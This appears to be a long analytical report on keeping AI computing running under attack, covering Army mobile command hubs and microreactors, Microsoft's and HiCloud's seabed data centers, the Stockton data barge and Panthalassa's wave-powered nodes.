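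Ivy Mass was a better test of computing on the move. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division commander, rode in the main hub, an eight-wheeled armored vehicle called a Stryker. Crews in tanks and other vehicles used its applications as they drove, according to *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026). The AI tools helped soldiers recognize targets, predict supply needs and plan missions. A red team of soldiers and specialists playing the enemy attacked the units' networks and radio links. Bailey and Walker, who work for the Army's program office, do not say how many of the attacks succeeded.

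During the desert exercise in July, some Starlink terminals overheated at temperatures above 100°F (38°C), which slowed data. Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026) reported that the units had no contractors with them, so soldiers soaked T-shirts in ice water and laid them over the antennas. That worked well enough for Brigadier General Shane Taylor to question whether the Army should pay four times as much for tougher equipment. The Army is also discussing what cooling it could add to vehicles. Wet T-shirts are probably adequate for a division in an exercise, but a dispersed post short of water would have more trouble using them.

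Soldiers also described fairly frequent connection problems and applications that did not show all the data they needed, according to DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026). They liked the live tracking of friendly positions and some of the AI tools. Joe Welch, who buys command systems for the Army, said data and applications for higher headquarters are easier to supply than radios and computers for small units near the front. Ellis called the system "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). The Army still decided to extend it to other units, starting with I Corps, a headquarters focused on the Pacific.

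Security was an early problem. In October 2025, BNN Bloomberg (2025) carried a report on an internal Army memo that described "fundamental security" problems in the prototype and advised treating it as a "very high risk". The Army has since held several more exercises and may have fixed many of the faults. Any that remain could affect every hub that runs the same software.

The exercises also could not reproduce every threat from a real enemy, such as the bombing of the hubs. Simulation specialists filled the network with messages from imaginary units to see how it coped with heavy traffic, and more than 100 assessors recorded the results. Borgeson (2026) reported in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* that the team hopes to add a fuller model of "non-kinetic effects", which include jamming and cyberattacks, by the next experiment.

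A hub that loses its links will keep computing, but its data soon goes out of date. Its model can still translate a captured document but can't track an enemy column without current sensor data. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* similarly says that models in the field are only as good as the data they can take in.

### Transportable reactors and fuel convoys

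The US military has sponsored two programs for very small nuclear reactors, which could power a one-megawatt container that would otherwise need a tanker of diesel every four days.

Project Pele, which began under the Defense Department's Strategic Capabilities Office, is developing a mobile nuclear reactor. BWXT, which also builds reactors for the US Navy, is making the prototype. It should supply one to two megawatts of electricity and fit into four 20-foot containers that can travel by truck, train or C-17 transport aircraft, according to BWXT's *Project Pele* (2026). The reactor has a design life of three years. Its fuel is uranium grains the size of poppy seeds, each coated in ceramic layers that withstand very high temperatures.

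The designers want a crew to be able to assemble and start the reactor within 72 hours. Shutting it down, cooling it and preparing it for transport should take less than a week, BWXT told Reuters Events' *Military microreactor helps forge path for advanced nuclear*. The company then expected to ship the reactor to Idaho National Laboratory (INL) by 2025. The first fuel arrived there in late 2025, according to INL's *INL advances Department of War's Project Pele demonstration microreactor* (2025), but BWXT now plans to ship the reactor during 2027. Pele has therefore not yet produced electricity or been tested for disassembly and reassembly.

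Janus is a separate Army program for reactors at permanent bases. In August 2026 the Army chose five companies and five bases in the United States, with up to $2.2 billion in public funding, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches agreement with private industry for nuclear micro-reactors* (2026). The Army expects the companies to build more than 20 reactors, and the first should start by September 2028. Each reactor will produce 1 to 20 megawatts, and the bases will stay connected to the grid in normal times, Utility Dive reported. An official told PBS that the Army picked five companies in case one or more fail.

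For a megawatt of computing, a reactor can replace the convoys that carry fuel for electricity. With cooling included, the site needs about 1.25 megawatts, which is within the Pele reactor's planned output range. Diesel generators supplying the same power would burn about 8.9 million liters over three years, which would take nearly 300 tanker deliveries.

The reactor would not make the computers much more mobile, though. If packing took seven days, the drive one day and assembly three, each move would interrupt power for 11 days. A reactor that had to be available 90 percent of the time would therefore have to stay at each site for about 99 days. If a strike came a day after the reactor was discovered, the reactor would have left in only one case out of 99. Keeping the computers running during a move would also require diesel generators, and therefore some fuel tankers.

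A reactor would also be no easier to hide from a heat sensor than diesel generators. BWXT's planned larger design turns 60 megawatts of heat into 20 megawatts of electricity. At the same efficiency, a reactor supplying a one-megawatt computing site would give off about 3.8 megawatts of heat, including the heat from the computers, compared with 3.4 megawatts for the diesel version. Its main advantage for concealment may be that it doesn't need diesel deliveries by tankers, which can lead an observer to the site.

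Front-line computers need too little power for reactors to matter. A 10-kilowatt system with the same overhead would burn about 80 liters of diesel a day, or four jerrycans, and the vehicles around it would burn much more. According to Reuters Events, the military does not intend to take Pele into combat zones, for security reasons and because forward bases do not need megawatts. Pele and Janus could power a computing reserve at a rear base if the grid failed, but soldiers near the front would still depend on fuel trucks.

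### How much power has worked on the move

Manufacturers give size and setup time more often than power, so most of the figures below are rough estimates based on each system's size and the electricity available to it.

| System | Likely power for computing | Computes while moving? |
|---|---|---|
| Dell's GB10 | up to 0.24 kW | no, it stays at the base |
| Google's appliance | 1 to 2 kW | no |
| The Army's Stryker hub | a few kW | yes, during Ivy Mass |
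| Anduril's Menace-I | tens of kW | probably not |
| A container powered by Pele | about 1 MW | no, and not yet tested |

The power available on a Stryker armored vehicle sets the practical limit for computing on the move. An upgraded Stryker generates about 25 kilowatts for everything on board, including radios and cooling. A single AI rack at the Naval Postgraduate School in California draws about 135 kilowatts at its peak, over five times as much, and relies on a building's power and water, according to the school's *NVIDIA DGX GB300*.

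Public trials have shown kilowatts of computing in moving vehicles, and perhaps tens of kilowatts in containers that are parked before their computers start. None has shown a megawatt in either setting. At five kilowatts per vehicle, an army would need 200 vehicles to reach one megawatt, equal to about two-thirds of the Strykers in a brigade. Even then, the vehicles could not train a large model together in the usual way, because field radios carry around 100 megabits a second at best, thousands of times less than the links inside an AI data center.

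## Project Natick and China's data centers on the seabed

Army vehicles carry only a few kilowatts of computing because each one has to bring its own power and cooling. A data center on the seabed cannot move, but it is surrounded by cold water, and the kind of drone that hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf cannot reach it. Microsoft placed two test data centers on the seabed, in 2015 and 2018, and the Chinese company HiCloud now runs commercial sites off Hainan and Shanghai. Both companies wanted cheap cooling, quick construction and short distances to users on the coast, and neither has presented survival in a war as a goal.

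### Microsoft's two vessels

Sean James, a Microsoft employee who had served on a US Navy submarine, proposed underwater data centers in an internal paper in 2013. Microsoft says it began Project Natick the next year and placed its first vessel on the seafloor about a kilometer off the Pacific coast in August 2015. Fortune (2016) reported that the vessel sat 30 feet (9 meters) down near San Luis Obispo, California, and ran for 105 days while staff monitored it from Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle. It used 1.07 watts in total for every watt that reached the servers, compared with 1.25 watts in Google's container hall.

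The second vessel, Northern Isles, was big enough for practical use. It was a steel cylinder 12.2 meters long, about the size of a 40-foot shipping container, and held 12 racks with 864 servers and 27.6 petabytes of disk storage. The French warship and submarine builder Naval Group made it. On June 1, 2018, a crew lowered it 36 meters (117 feet) to the seafloor off Scotland's Orkney Islands. A cable to shore carried its data and connected it to the islands' power grid, which runs on wind, solar, tidal and wave energy.

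The crew had filled the vessel with dry nitrogen at normal air pressure and sealed it. In this type of design, pumps push seawater through radiators on the backs of the server racks, and the water carries the servers' heat back out to sea. Northern Isles drew 240 kilowatts. If the water left 10°C warmer than it came in, about six liters a second would have removed all that heat, with no chillers, cooling towers or fresh water.

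Northern Isles was small by AI standards. Its 240 kilowatts, an average of 20 per rack, would run about two of today's 72-chip racks. Microsoft's engineers discussed linking a dozen or more such vessels to offer the company's full range of cloud services, but 12 together would have drawn only 2.9 megawatts.

Microsoft aimed to have a vessel running within 90 days of leaving the factory, a little faster than Armada's Leviathan, which needs 12 weeks of setup plus delivery time. Placing the vessel on the seabed was harder than positioning a container on land. Waves at the Orkney site can exceed 60 feet (18 meters) in storms. Lowering the vessel required a full day, unusually calm seas, and a barge with winches and underwater robots. Raising it in July 2020 required the same, according to Microsoft.

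### Why fewer servers failed

Northern Isles ran for 25 months and eight days with nobody touching the servers. Six of its 855 servers failed, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. (Microsoft counts 864 servers, which barely changes the failure rate.) Microsoft also ran 135 servers in an ordinary data center on land for comparison, and eight of those failed. The failure rates were 0.7 percent under water and 5.9 percent on land, hence Microsoft's statement that the submerged servers failed one-eighth as often.

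That ratio is imprecise because it rests on only 14 failures. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1/24 to 1/3. The submerged servers almost certainly failed less often than the ones on land, since about 51 of them would have failed at the land rate.

Microsoft's team thought the submerged servers failed less often for two main reasons. Nitrogen corrodes metal less than oxygen does, and nobody was in the vessel to bump into equipment while replacing parts. The company also pointed to the sea's steady temperature. The experiment can't show how much each factor contributed, because the submerged servers had all three advantages and the servers on land had none. Separating the factors would have taken more groups, such as servers on land in nitrogen-filled cabinets or in a room that no technician entered. The two groups may also have done different work, since the land servers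 stood among machines serving cloud customers.

After raising the vessel, the team sampled the gas inside and sent failed servers to headquarters for analysis. Microsoft still states on its project page that the team believes nitrogen and the absence of people made the servers more reliable. If they are right, the sea contributed little to reliability, and a sealed, nitrogen-filled container in a warehouse would do about as well. Microsoft also saw this possibility and hoped to use the findings on land.

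### Running for years without repair

The low number of failures matters more for survival than the comparison with land. At the rate seen in Northern Isles, a sealed vessel would lose less than 2 percent of its servers in five years, the longest that Microsoft planned to leave one unattended. Even at the land rate, it would lose only about 14 percent. An operator could switch off the broken servers and keep running the rest, as Microsoft intended to do.

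A sealed vessel would be valuable during an attack because it needs no crew until something outside it breaks. Amazon could not start repairs in the Gulf until it knew that its crews would be safe. Microsoft said in 2020 that Natick's reliability had led to talks with the part of its cloud business that serves customers who need "tactical and critical datacenters" anywhere in the world.

However, Natick's servers were much simpler than current AI hardware. They were Microsoft's standard models with an added programmable chip, and they ran far cooler than a rack of 72 AI chips. AI chips have frequent faults, as Meta found with Llama 3, but an operator can clear many of these faults from shore by restarting the software. If, say, 5 percent of the chips failed permanently each year, 77 percent would still be working after five years, which would be enough for inference.

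Shared parts are a bigger worry than single chips or servers because a failed pump, power converter or network switch could stop a rack or the whole vessel. Designers can install spares of each, but these take up space. Satellites have the same problem because they are also hard to visit. A seabed vessel can at least be raised, although Kshetri (2026), a management professor, pointed out in *AI's land problem is pushing data centers into the ocean* that the operator may have to raise the whole module to fix one computer.

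### Why Microsoft stopped

Noelle Walsh, the head of Microsoft's data center operations, told Data Center Dynamics, "I'm not building subsea data centers anywhere in the world," and added, "My team worked on it, and it worked." Kshetri dates the end of Project Natick to 2024. Microsoft said separately that it would keep using Natick as a "research platform" for ideas about reliability and sustainability, such as cooling servers by immersing them in liquid.

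Microsoft has not said why it stopped, so the explanations come from outsiders. Mark Seymour, an engineer at the design software company Cadence, told ITPro that underwater equipment is hard to service and upgrade, which makes it a poor fit for "a very fast-changing world". ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* presents this as the reason the idea was never going to work. Kshetri mentions similar views, along with the difficulty of getting environmental permits.

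Seymour's explanation is plausible. Companies have been replacing their AI chips quickly, and the chips in a vessel that stays shut for five years would be well behind by the end. That is a strong objection for a company competing to train the best model, but a weaker one for a reserve, which needs to run a good enough model when the main sites are gone.

### HiCloud's cabins off Hainan

Unlike Microsoft, HiCloud, also called Hailanyun, sold underwater computing to customers. Beijing Highlander Digital Technology, a maritime technology company, founded it in 2020. HiCloud's first commercial site, off Lingshui on the southern Chinese island of Hainan, is backed by the provincial body that manages state-owned companies.

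Reports disagree about when the Hainan site opened, partly because HiCloud built it in stages. HiCloud placed the first equipment in December 2022 and lowered two more containers in November 2023, according to Scientific American's *China Is Putting Data Centers in the Ocean to Keep Them Cool*. *Data hubs advance digital economy* (Wang and Chen, 2025) says the first phase was completed in November 2023 and an AI computing center opened there in February 2025.

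Each cabin sits 35 meters underwater and has 24 racks for up to 500 servers, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. The module that HiCloud added in February 2025 is 18 meters long and holds about 400 servers. It connects to the earlier equipment and reaches customers through a station on shore, Data Center Dynamics reported.

The plan is for 100 cabins in three phases. ITPro wrote that 100 were already under water, but that is the planned total. *China Launches 1300-ton Commercial Undersea Data Center*, an article by Manoj on a market research company's website, gives the only cost estimate for the whole project, $879 million, which needs confirmation.

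HiCloud publicly describes its Hainan site in terms of servers and requests rather than megawatts. If the racks draw about 12 kilowatts each, as HiCloud's racks in Shanghai do, each cabin would draw roughly 290 kilowatts, slightly more than Northern Isles. All 100 cabins would draw about 29 megawatts, less than 3 percent of the power of the largest AI site today.

HiCloud has not disclosed which chips the AI module contains. Chinese media reported that it can handle 7,000 requests a second to DeepSeek, a Chinese family of open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. That suggests the module does inference, but the figure is hard to compare with those for other data centers without knowing which DeepSeek model it runs and how long the answers are. A small model giving short answers needs a tiny fraction of the computing that a large model giving long answers does.

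Ten companies had signed up to use the site by the time the AI module arrived. Pu Ding, who manages the Hainan project, compared his company to a property developer that builds "computing shops" for clients such as Alibaba Cloud. The company lists training large AI models among the site's uses, but a few hundred kilowatts per cabin would limit customers to training small models or fine-tuning existing ones.

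### How large the Shanghai site really is

HiCloud's second site is about 10 kilometers off Lingang, a development zone in Shanghai, among the turbines of an offshore wind farm. The partners signed the agreement in June 2025 and finished construction that October. The project has a total capacity of 24 megawatts and involved an investment of 1.6 billion yuan (about $226 million), according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China completes construction of world's first wind-powered underwater data center* (2025).

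Only the first phase of HiCloud's Shanghai data center is operating. *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai* (Zhang, 2026) gives its capacity as 2.3 megawatts, out of 24 for both phases together. Several outlets reported that the full 24 megawatts were in operation, including Tom's Hardware, which described a 24-megawatt facility with nearly 2,000 servers, and Fierce Network, in *China’s HiCloud goes under the sea with new data center*.

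The number of racks supports the lower figure. Huanqiu, a Chinese state news site, reports 192 racks of about 12 kilowatts each, or about 2.3 megawatts in total. Each rack would have to draw 125 kilowatts for the total to reach 24 megawatts. According to Caixin Global (2026), construction of the second phase had not begun in June 2026 but was due to start later that year.

Sources also give different opening dates. Zhang and Caixin Global say the site began operating in February 2026, while China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) says it officially began operating in May. Tom's Hardware reconciles the two by describing February as a trial and May as the start of full commercial service.

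| | Northern Isles | One Hainan cabin | Shanghai, first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 36 m | 35 m | 10 m |
| Racks | 12 | 24 | 192 |
| Power | 240 kW | perhaps 290 kW | 2.3 MW |
| Status | raised in July 2020 | in use | in use since February 2026 |

The Shanghai project costs $226 million for 24 megawatts, or about $9.4 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's figure for large data centers is $38 million per megawatt, of which $12 million pays for everything except servers and networks. HiCloud's figure therefore probably leaves out the computers, which would fit Pu's comparison with a property developer.

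The customers include the state-owned company China Telecom and a local computing provider, LinkWise, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *World's first underwater data center drives sustainable computing* (2026). They use servers with graphics chips, the type most common in AI, to label data and develop Chinese language models. None of the reports names the chips.

Before the site opened, HiCloud's spokesperson Li Langping told Scientific American that the first phase would have enough computing power to train GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, in a day. That looks optimistic, because an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so 2.3 megawatts could run about 1,600 of them. At typical efficiency, they would need five or six days to repeat the training of GPT-3, an earlier model that took less computing to train than GPT-3.5.

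Seabed modules have one advantage over army vehicles for training. Short fiber cables can link them, so a group of modules could in principle train one model at full speed. The planned 24 megawatts would run about 17,000 H100s, and HiCloud plans a 500-megawatt project, with about 40 percent of the power of Colossus 2. But modules that close together would be a single target, as would a row of Leviathans.

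### Where the Shanghai site gets its power

China Daily describes a direct connection that bypasses the usual grid. Submarine cables containing both power lines and optical fiber run from the wind farm to the servers. Caixin Global reports that HiCloud still buys the electricity through the state grid, at more than twice the price of buying it directly from the wind farm, and that the site can also draw on the onshore grid and backup diesel generators.

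The Shanghai site has three sources of power, so it is better prepared for a blackout than Northern Isles, which had only its cable. Including cooling and losses, the first phase uses at most 2.65 megawatts, about 1.3 percent of the 200 megawatts the wind farm can produce in a strong wind. If an attack cut the site off from the mainland grid, the turbines could in theory keep it running without fuel.

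Whether they could do so in practice depends on equipment that the reports don't describe. Ordinary wind turbines synchronize with the grid's alternating current and shut down when the grid fails, unless the operator has added controls and batteries that let them run alone. The wind can also drop for days, and the diesel generators would then need fuel delivered by boat.

### What water protects against

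Seawater hides a vessel well from aircraft and satellites, because radar can't penetrate it and cameras see only a short way into it. The sea also dilutes waste heat, which is hard to conceal on land. According to Scientific American, Microsoft's researchers calculated that water a few meters downstream of a Natick vessel would be a few thousandths of a degree warmer at most. HiCloud has said that a test module in the Pearl River warmed the surrounding water by less than one degree.

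A searcher in the water would have to rely mostly on sonar. Underwater cameras see about 20 meters in clear water and five meters or less in murky water, according to *Active Localization of Close-range Adversarial Acoustic Sources for Underwater Data Center Surveillance* (2025), by Abdullah, Blow and colleagues at the University of Florida. Sonar can cover a known stretch of coast fairly quickly. A boat that moves at two meters a second and scans a strip 100 meters wide would search 100 square kilometers in about six days.

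Depth also protects against aerial drones. A Shahed diving at a vessel like Northern Isles would explode at the surface, 36 meters above the servers, and many cheap drones would do no better. An attacker would need divers, underwater vehicles or naval weapons, which fewer groups have and which are harder to use far from home.

The Shanghai site has much less of this protection. Its servers are underwater, but their power equipment is on a steel platform above them that rises more than 20 meters out of the sea. HiCloud chose this layout to make maintenance cheaper than it was for an earlier trial module. A drone strike on the platform could cut off the servers' electricity without damaging them, much as a strike on the chillers can shut down a data center on land. More than 50 wind turbines also make the location easy to recognize.

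An attack that reaches a seabed vessel could do more damage than one on a building on land. Unlike a hole in a building's wall, a crack in the vessel could flood every rack, because at 36 meters the pressure outside is about four and a half times the pressure inside. Water also carries the shock of an explosion farther than air does.

### Sound as a threat to storage

Sound can damage computers under water without breaking the vessel. A hard disk reads data from spinning platters with a head that floats just above them, and strong vibration can throw the head off its track. Sheldon, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *AquaSonic* that playing sound into the water could disrupt submerged storage this way. The University of Florida (2024), where most of the team worked, reported that some disks were permanently destroyed.

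The researchers tested hard disks in metal enclosures, not a working commercial site. Abdullah and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on a real site would depend on its walls, its racks and how sound passes through them. HiCloud's and Microsoft's vessels might be more or less sensitive than the test equipment.

Most of the team's later work is about defense. The university reported that a machine learning program could recognize a sound attack early enough for the system to respond before crashing. Abdullah and colleagues then developed a way to find the source using one underwater microphone fixed to the data center and another on a small robot. In simulations, it usually located the source to within a meter. The team also tried it in open water with a floating test structure. *On Distributed Sensing and Adversarial Localization of Narrowband Acoustic Sources* (2026) addresses the same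 threat to offshore sites.

The simplest way to protect an AI reserve from sound is to avoid hard disks. Solid-state drives have no moving parts, so in theory they are not vulnerable. They cost more, which is why cloud companies keep 80 to 90 percent of their data on hard disks, but a reserve wouldn't need to store much. A trillion-weight model fits in about a terabyte, while Northern Isles carried 27,600 terabytes of disk. Sound is therefore a minor threat to a vessel that only runs models, though it is a serious one to an underwater archive.

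### Cables, charts and repair ships

The cable is a harder problem, because a seabed data center without one is useless. Radio waves hardly travel through seawater, so a fully submerged vessel can't switch to Starlink as a container can. It would need an antenna on a buoy or a platform, which would help an attacker find it. The cable also reveals the location, because authorities mark cables and obstructions on sea charts so that ships don't anchor on them, and anyone can buy the charts.

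Ships can easily cut cables, as several recent cases show. On December 25, 2024, a power cable between Finland and Estonia failed, together with several data cables. Finnish investigators suspected that an oil tanker, the Eagle S, had dragged its anchor across them. A Helsinki court dismissed the case in October 2025, finding that it had no jurisdiction. In June 2025, a Taiwanese court sentenced a Chinese captain to three years in prison for damaging a data cable off Taiwan's coast.

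An attacker may be more tempted to damage a cable than to launch a drone strike, because the damage can look like an accident. Ships damage cables by mistake every year, and it is difficult to prove what a captain intended, so a government that would retaliate for a missile strike might hesitate to do so when a ship's anchor damages a cable.

Repair times depend on the type of cable. Crews fixed a data cable between Finland and Germany about ten days after it broke in November 2024, but the power cable between Finland and Estonia was out of service for almost six months. The power cable was much larger than a data center would need, so the comparison is rough. Both repairs also took place in peacetime. A repair ship has to stay in one known place for days, and its owner might refuse to send it into a war zone.

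Zhang reports that the first phase in Shanghai has two main submarine cables. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of surviving an attack, the site would have a 96 percent chance of keeping at least one. If they run side by side, one anchor could cut both, so the second cable would add little protection. Separate routes to separate landing points would be much safer, though each would add several kilometers of cable.

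Customers can also protect themselves by moving their work elsewhere before or after a cable fails. In May 2026 China Telecom sent computing tasks from Lingang to a data center in Karamay, more than 4,000 kilometers away in Xinjiang, Caixin Global reported. China Telecom wanted to use cheap renewable power in the west. The test cut the local power load by 75 percent, and the tasks kept running on different types of chips. China Telecom has made similar transfers to two other provinces, but the transfers are still experiments, and a shortage of advanced chips limits how much work the distant sites can take.

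## Barges, ships and floating computing nodes

A surface vessel lacks the cover that water gives a seabed module, but it can carry a satellite antenna above the water and can move under tow or its own power. Companies have proposed floating data centers ranging from a few kilowatts to hundreds of megawatts. The one with the longest commercial record, a barge in California, has made a single working voyage.

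### The Nautilus barge at Stockton

Nautilus Data Technologies, founded in 2015 to cool servers with natural water, built its first data center on a barge hull from 1969. The shipbuilder Lind Marine refitted the hull near San Francisco and added 125 tons of steel, DatacenterDynamics reported. The barge then traveled 50 miles to the inland Port of Stockton in about six hours, and crews needed another 48 hours to connect power and fiber, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Data Vessel*. Nautilus launched the data center in 2021.

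The barge can supply about 7 megawatts of IT power. Pumps send filtered river water through a heat exchanger, where it absorbs heat from a separate loop of clean water that cools the racks. The river water goes back about 4°F (2.2°C) warmer. An attacker could disable most data centers on land by hitting their chillers or cooling towers, but the barge has neither.

Nearly everything else the barge needs comes from the shore. A substation on the quay supplies its electricity through cables carried on two aluminum trusses. Two fiber routes link the barge to an 18-mile ring around the city. According to Nautilus Data Technologies' *Stockton 1 Data Center*, the backup generators have fuel for 26 hours at full load, and two suppliers are contracted to deliver more. An attacker who destroyed the substation and stopped the fuel deliveries would shut the barge down in about a day.

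DatacenterDynamics reported that an undisclosed AI company signed up for 2.5 megawatts. That is enough power for about 1,800 H100s and slightly more than the total capacity of HiCloud's first phase off Shanghai.

Other tenants use the barge as a backup site. San Joaquin County keeps disaster recovery systems there, and Stockton's chief information officer, Jamil Niazi, planned to add copies of police and fire department data, according to Industry Insider — California's *For Stockton Data Barge, It's All About Colocation, Colocation, Colocation*. Niazi liked having a site that felt like another city but was five minutes away. A backup that close would help if a fire destroyed the city's main server room, but an attack on the area could easily disable both sites.

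There is no public record of the barge moving since it reached Stockton. Its owner doesn't seem to plan to move it, since the sale listing, Showcase's *1002 Embarcadero*, describes a "permanently affixed floating platform". Nautilus put the site on the market in November 2024, according to Baxtel's *Nautilus Stockton*. The price was $45 million, tenants had leased 86 percent of the capacity, and Nautilus hoped to keep a 15 percent stake, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Nautilus puts Stockton floating barge data center up for sale at $45m*. It is unclear whether anyone bought it. The barge was still working in January 2026, when MarineLink interviewed Mike Complita of Elliott Bay Design Group, the naval architects who helped design it, for *Floating Data Centers* (2026).

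The barge is therefore transportable, like most container data centers, but would be much easier to relocate than containers of the same capacity. Moving 7 megawatts by road would take 56 truckloads, at eight per megawatt, while a tug can tow the whole barge in one trip. If disconnecting it took a day, an operator could tow it 50 miles and have it running again in a little over three days.

Moving a floating data center out of range of an attack would work only if a second berth were ready, with a substation, fiber and permits. Nautilus needed approvals covering fish, wetlands, water and air before it could open in Stockton. Preparing a spare berth in peacetime would still cost much less than buying spare chips, and it would let an operator move the existing chips when an attack seemed likely, but nobody appears to have done this.

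### Larger vessels that exist only as plans

Several shipbuilders and shipping companies have announced much bigger floating data centers, but none has opened one. Keppel, a Singapore company that invested in Nautilus, was interested in building them in Singapore because land there is scarce. Samsung Heavy Industries, a Korean shipbuilder, is promoting a 50-megawatt design, according to Sacra's *AI Compute Unlocks Commercial Wave Energy*. *Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale* (Chernicoff, 2026) describes other proposals, ranging from 30-megawatt barges to 200-megawatt concepts.

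In Japan, the shipping company NYK leads a group that wants to moor data centers at existing quays. The group agreed in 2025 to try a small solar-powered data center on a floating platform in Yokohama's harbor. It has since presented a commercial version without giving a capacity, location or timetable, according to MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (2026). The group regards ports as a first step because access, communications and independent power are still hard to arrange farther offshore.

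Some companies would pair the data center with a power ship, a floating power station that moors beside it. Mitsui O.S.K. Lines, another Japanese shipping company, is considering this for a ship in port, according to TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026). The startup Atomarine proposes up to six barges side by side, each of 75 to 100 megawatts, powered by a gas-burning vessel. Atomarine's *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure* also shows a later version with a reactor.

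A power ship would keep a computing barge running if an attack blacked out the local grid, and the two vessels could leave together. However, a row of barges with a gas carrier alongside would be about as easy to find as a data center on land. Gas supplies also add a fire risk that a grid connection doesn't.

### Cooling and powering 100 megawatts at sea

Complita told MarineLink that customers interested in AI now ask for 100 to 300 megawatts. Cooling a vessel of that size is fairly easy. The flow of seawater it needs is

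**flow = heat ÷ (density of seawater × heat capacity × temperature rise)**

For 100 megawatts and a rise of 5°C, that is 100,000,000 ÷ (1,025 × 3,990 × 5), or about 4.9 cubic meters a second.

The Stockton barge provides a check on this formula. Its eight pumps can move 12,000 gallons a minute, or about 0.76 cubic meters a second. At that flow, 7 megawatts of heat would warm the water by 2.2°C, which matches the reported rise. A 100-megawatt vessel would need about six and a half times as much water, or 52 pumps of the same size. Pumping against a resistance equal to a 10-meter lift would take around 0.7 megawatts, less than 1 percent of the computers' power.

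The intakes would be large because designers keep the water entering slowly enough for fish to swim away. At 15 centimeters a second, drawing in 4.9 cubic meters of water a second requires about 33 square meters of screen. Crews would also have to keep debris and marine growth off the screens.

Power is the harder problem. Complita pointed out that generators, fuel, exhaust systems and spares can take up more space than the data center itself. A vessel with 100 megawatts of computing needs 110 megawatts of electricity if pumps and losses add 10 percent. The naval reactor figures below are public estimates because navies keep the exact ones secret.

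| Source of power | Output | For a vessel that needs 110 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Generators of one of the largest cruise ships | just under 100 MW of electricity | slightly too little, with no spare |
| Reactor of a modern attack submarine | about 30 MW to the propeller | about a quarter |
| Two reactors of a Nimitz-class aircraft carrier | about 190 MW to the propellers | enough, if the turbines drove generators |
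| *Akademik Lomonosov*, with two reactors | 70 MW of electricity | enough for about 64 MW of computing |
| One of Bluecore Energy's planned reactor barges | 10 MW of electricity | 11 barges needed |

Ship engines could supply the power, since they are reliable and shipyards know how to install them. A good marine diesel burns about 180 grams of fuel per kilowatt-hour, so 110 megawatts would take about 475 tonnes a day. A vessel carrying 10,000 tonnes of fuel, about as much as a very large container ship, could run for three weeks. A tanker carrying 50,000 tonnes could then supply it for another 15 weeks. On land, 100 megawatts of computing would need 27 road tankers a day, so fuel logistics are much simpler at sea. But the tanker has to meet the vessel, and an enemy could follow or sink the tanker.

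A floating data center powered by a reactor would need no fuel deliveries for years. The world's only floating nuclear power station, the Russian barge *Akademik Lomonosov*, has supplied Pevek, an Arctic town of 4,000 people, since 2020, according to *Offshore nuclear barges could power ports and data centers* (Blum, 2026). The barge has no propulsion, so tugs had to tow it there. Bluecore, a California startup, wants to put small reactors on barges to power ports and data centers, but the project is still years away. Core Power, a British company, was reportedly talking to the Pentagon about floating reactors that would dock at naval bases and power military data centers, according to ITPro's *‘Panthalassa has opened the ocean frontier’*.

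No company has built a data center ship with its own power, but one could compute while moving, which none of the large systems on land can do. It would carry its generators, draw cooling water from its surroundings and be able to connect by satellite. A link of one gigabit per second could carry written answers to about 200,000 people at once. In principle, such a ship could run tens of megawatts of inference in the middle of an ocean, thousands of times as much as an army vehicle. Engineers would have to protect the servers, cooling and generators from the ship's motion, which Complita describes as a serious concern once a vessel leaves sheltered water.

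### How Panthalassa's nodes work

Panthalassa, a company in Portland, Oregon, wants to power its nodes with waves instead of fuel. Each node is a steel structure with a wide float at the surface and a long tube hanging below. It has no anchor or cable. Garth Sheldon-Coulson, the co-founder and chief executive, explained the design in Latitude Media's *Building inference data centers on the high seas*.

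As a wave lifts and drops the node, the column of water inside the tube tends to stay where it is. This relative motion forces seawater up into a pressurized reservoir near the top. The water then runs down through a turbine, which drives a generator, and returns to the tube. The turbine turns fairly steadily because the reservoir evens out the surges from the waves. In most versions, a battery can run the computers for another two to four hours.

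The lower hull is shaped so that the same up-and-down motion pushes water backward and drives the node forward. The node never stops moving, so the operator only has to steer. The computers sit in a sealed compartment filled with nitrogen, as in Microsoft's Project Natick, and the sea cools them.

The company prefers sites in the Southern Hemisphere, where waves average more than four meters and rarely fall below three. According to Sheldon-Coulson, about 2.5 megawatts of wave power passes through a 15-meter-wide stretch of that ocean. The usual formula for deep-water waves gives 1.3 to 1.8 megawatts over the same width for waves of 4.25 to 4.5 meters that arrive every 10 to 12 seconds, so his figure is high but not absurd. Based on simulations with about ten years of wave data, the company expects full power 99 to 99.8 percent of the time, but it has not yet shown this at sea.

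Published figures for the power of one node range from 30 kilowatts to a megawatt, largely because they describe different models:

| Model | Power | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean-3, for the North Pacific | about 30 kW | pilot, waiting to go to sea in December 2026 |
| Ocean-4, the first commercial product | about 200 kW | planned for 2027 |
| Larger nodes for the Southern Hemisphere | 200 kW to 1 MW, with about 400 kW thought cheapest | planned from early 2028 |

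An Ocean-3 could run about 21 H100s, or a quarter of a current AI rack. Supplying one megawatt would take 33 Ocean-3s or five Ocean-4s. Panthalassa would need more than 3,000 of its planned 400-kilowatt nodes to match the 1,246 megawatts of Colossus 2.

The nodes send their results to shore through Starlink, which adds about a tenth of a second. This delay hardly matters for a coding agent that works for minutes or hours. Sheldon-Coulson also wants to use the nodes for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and clusters on land train it on the scored attempts. Sheldon-Coulson rules out conventional training because it needs a single cluster of about 100 megawatts, although nearby nodes could exchange some data by radio.

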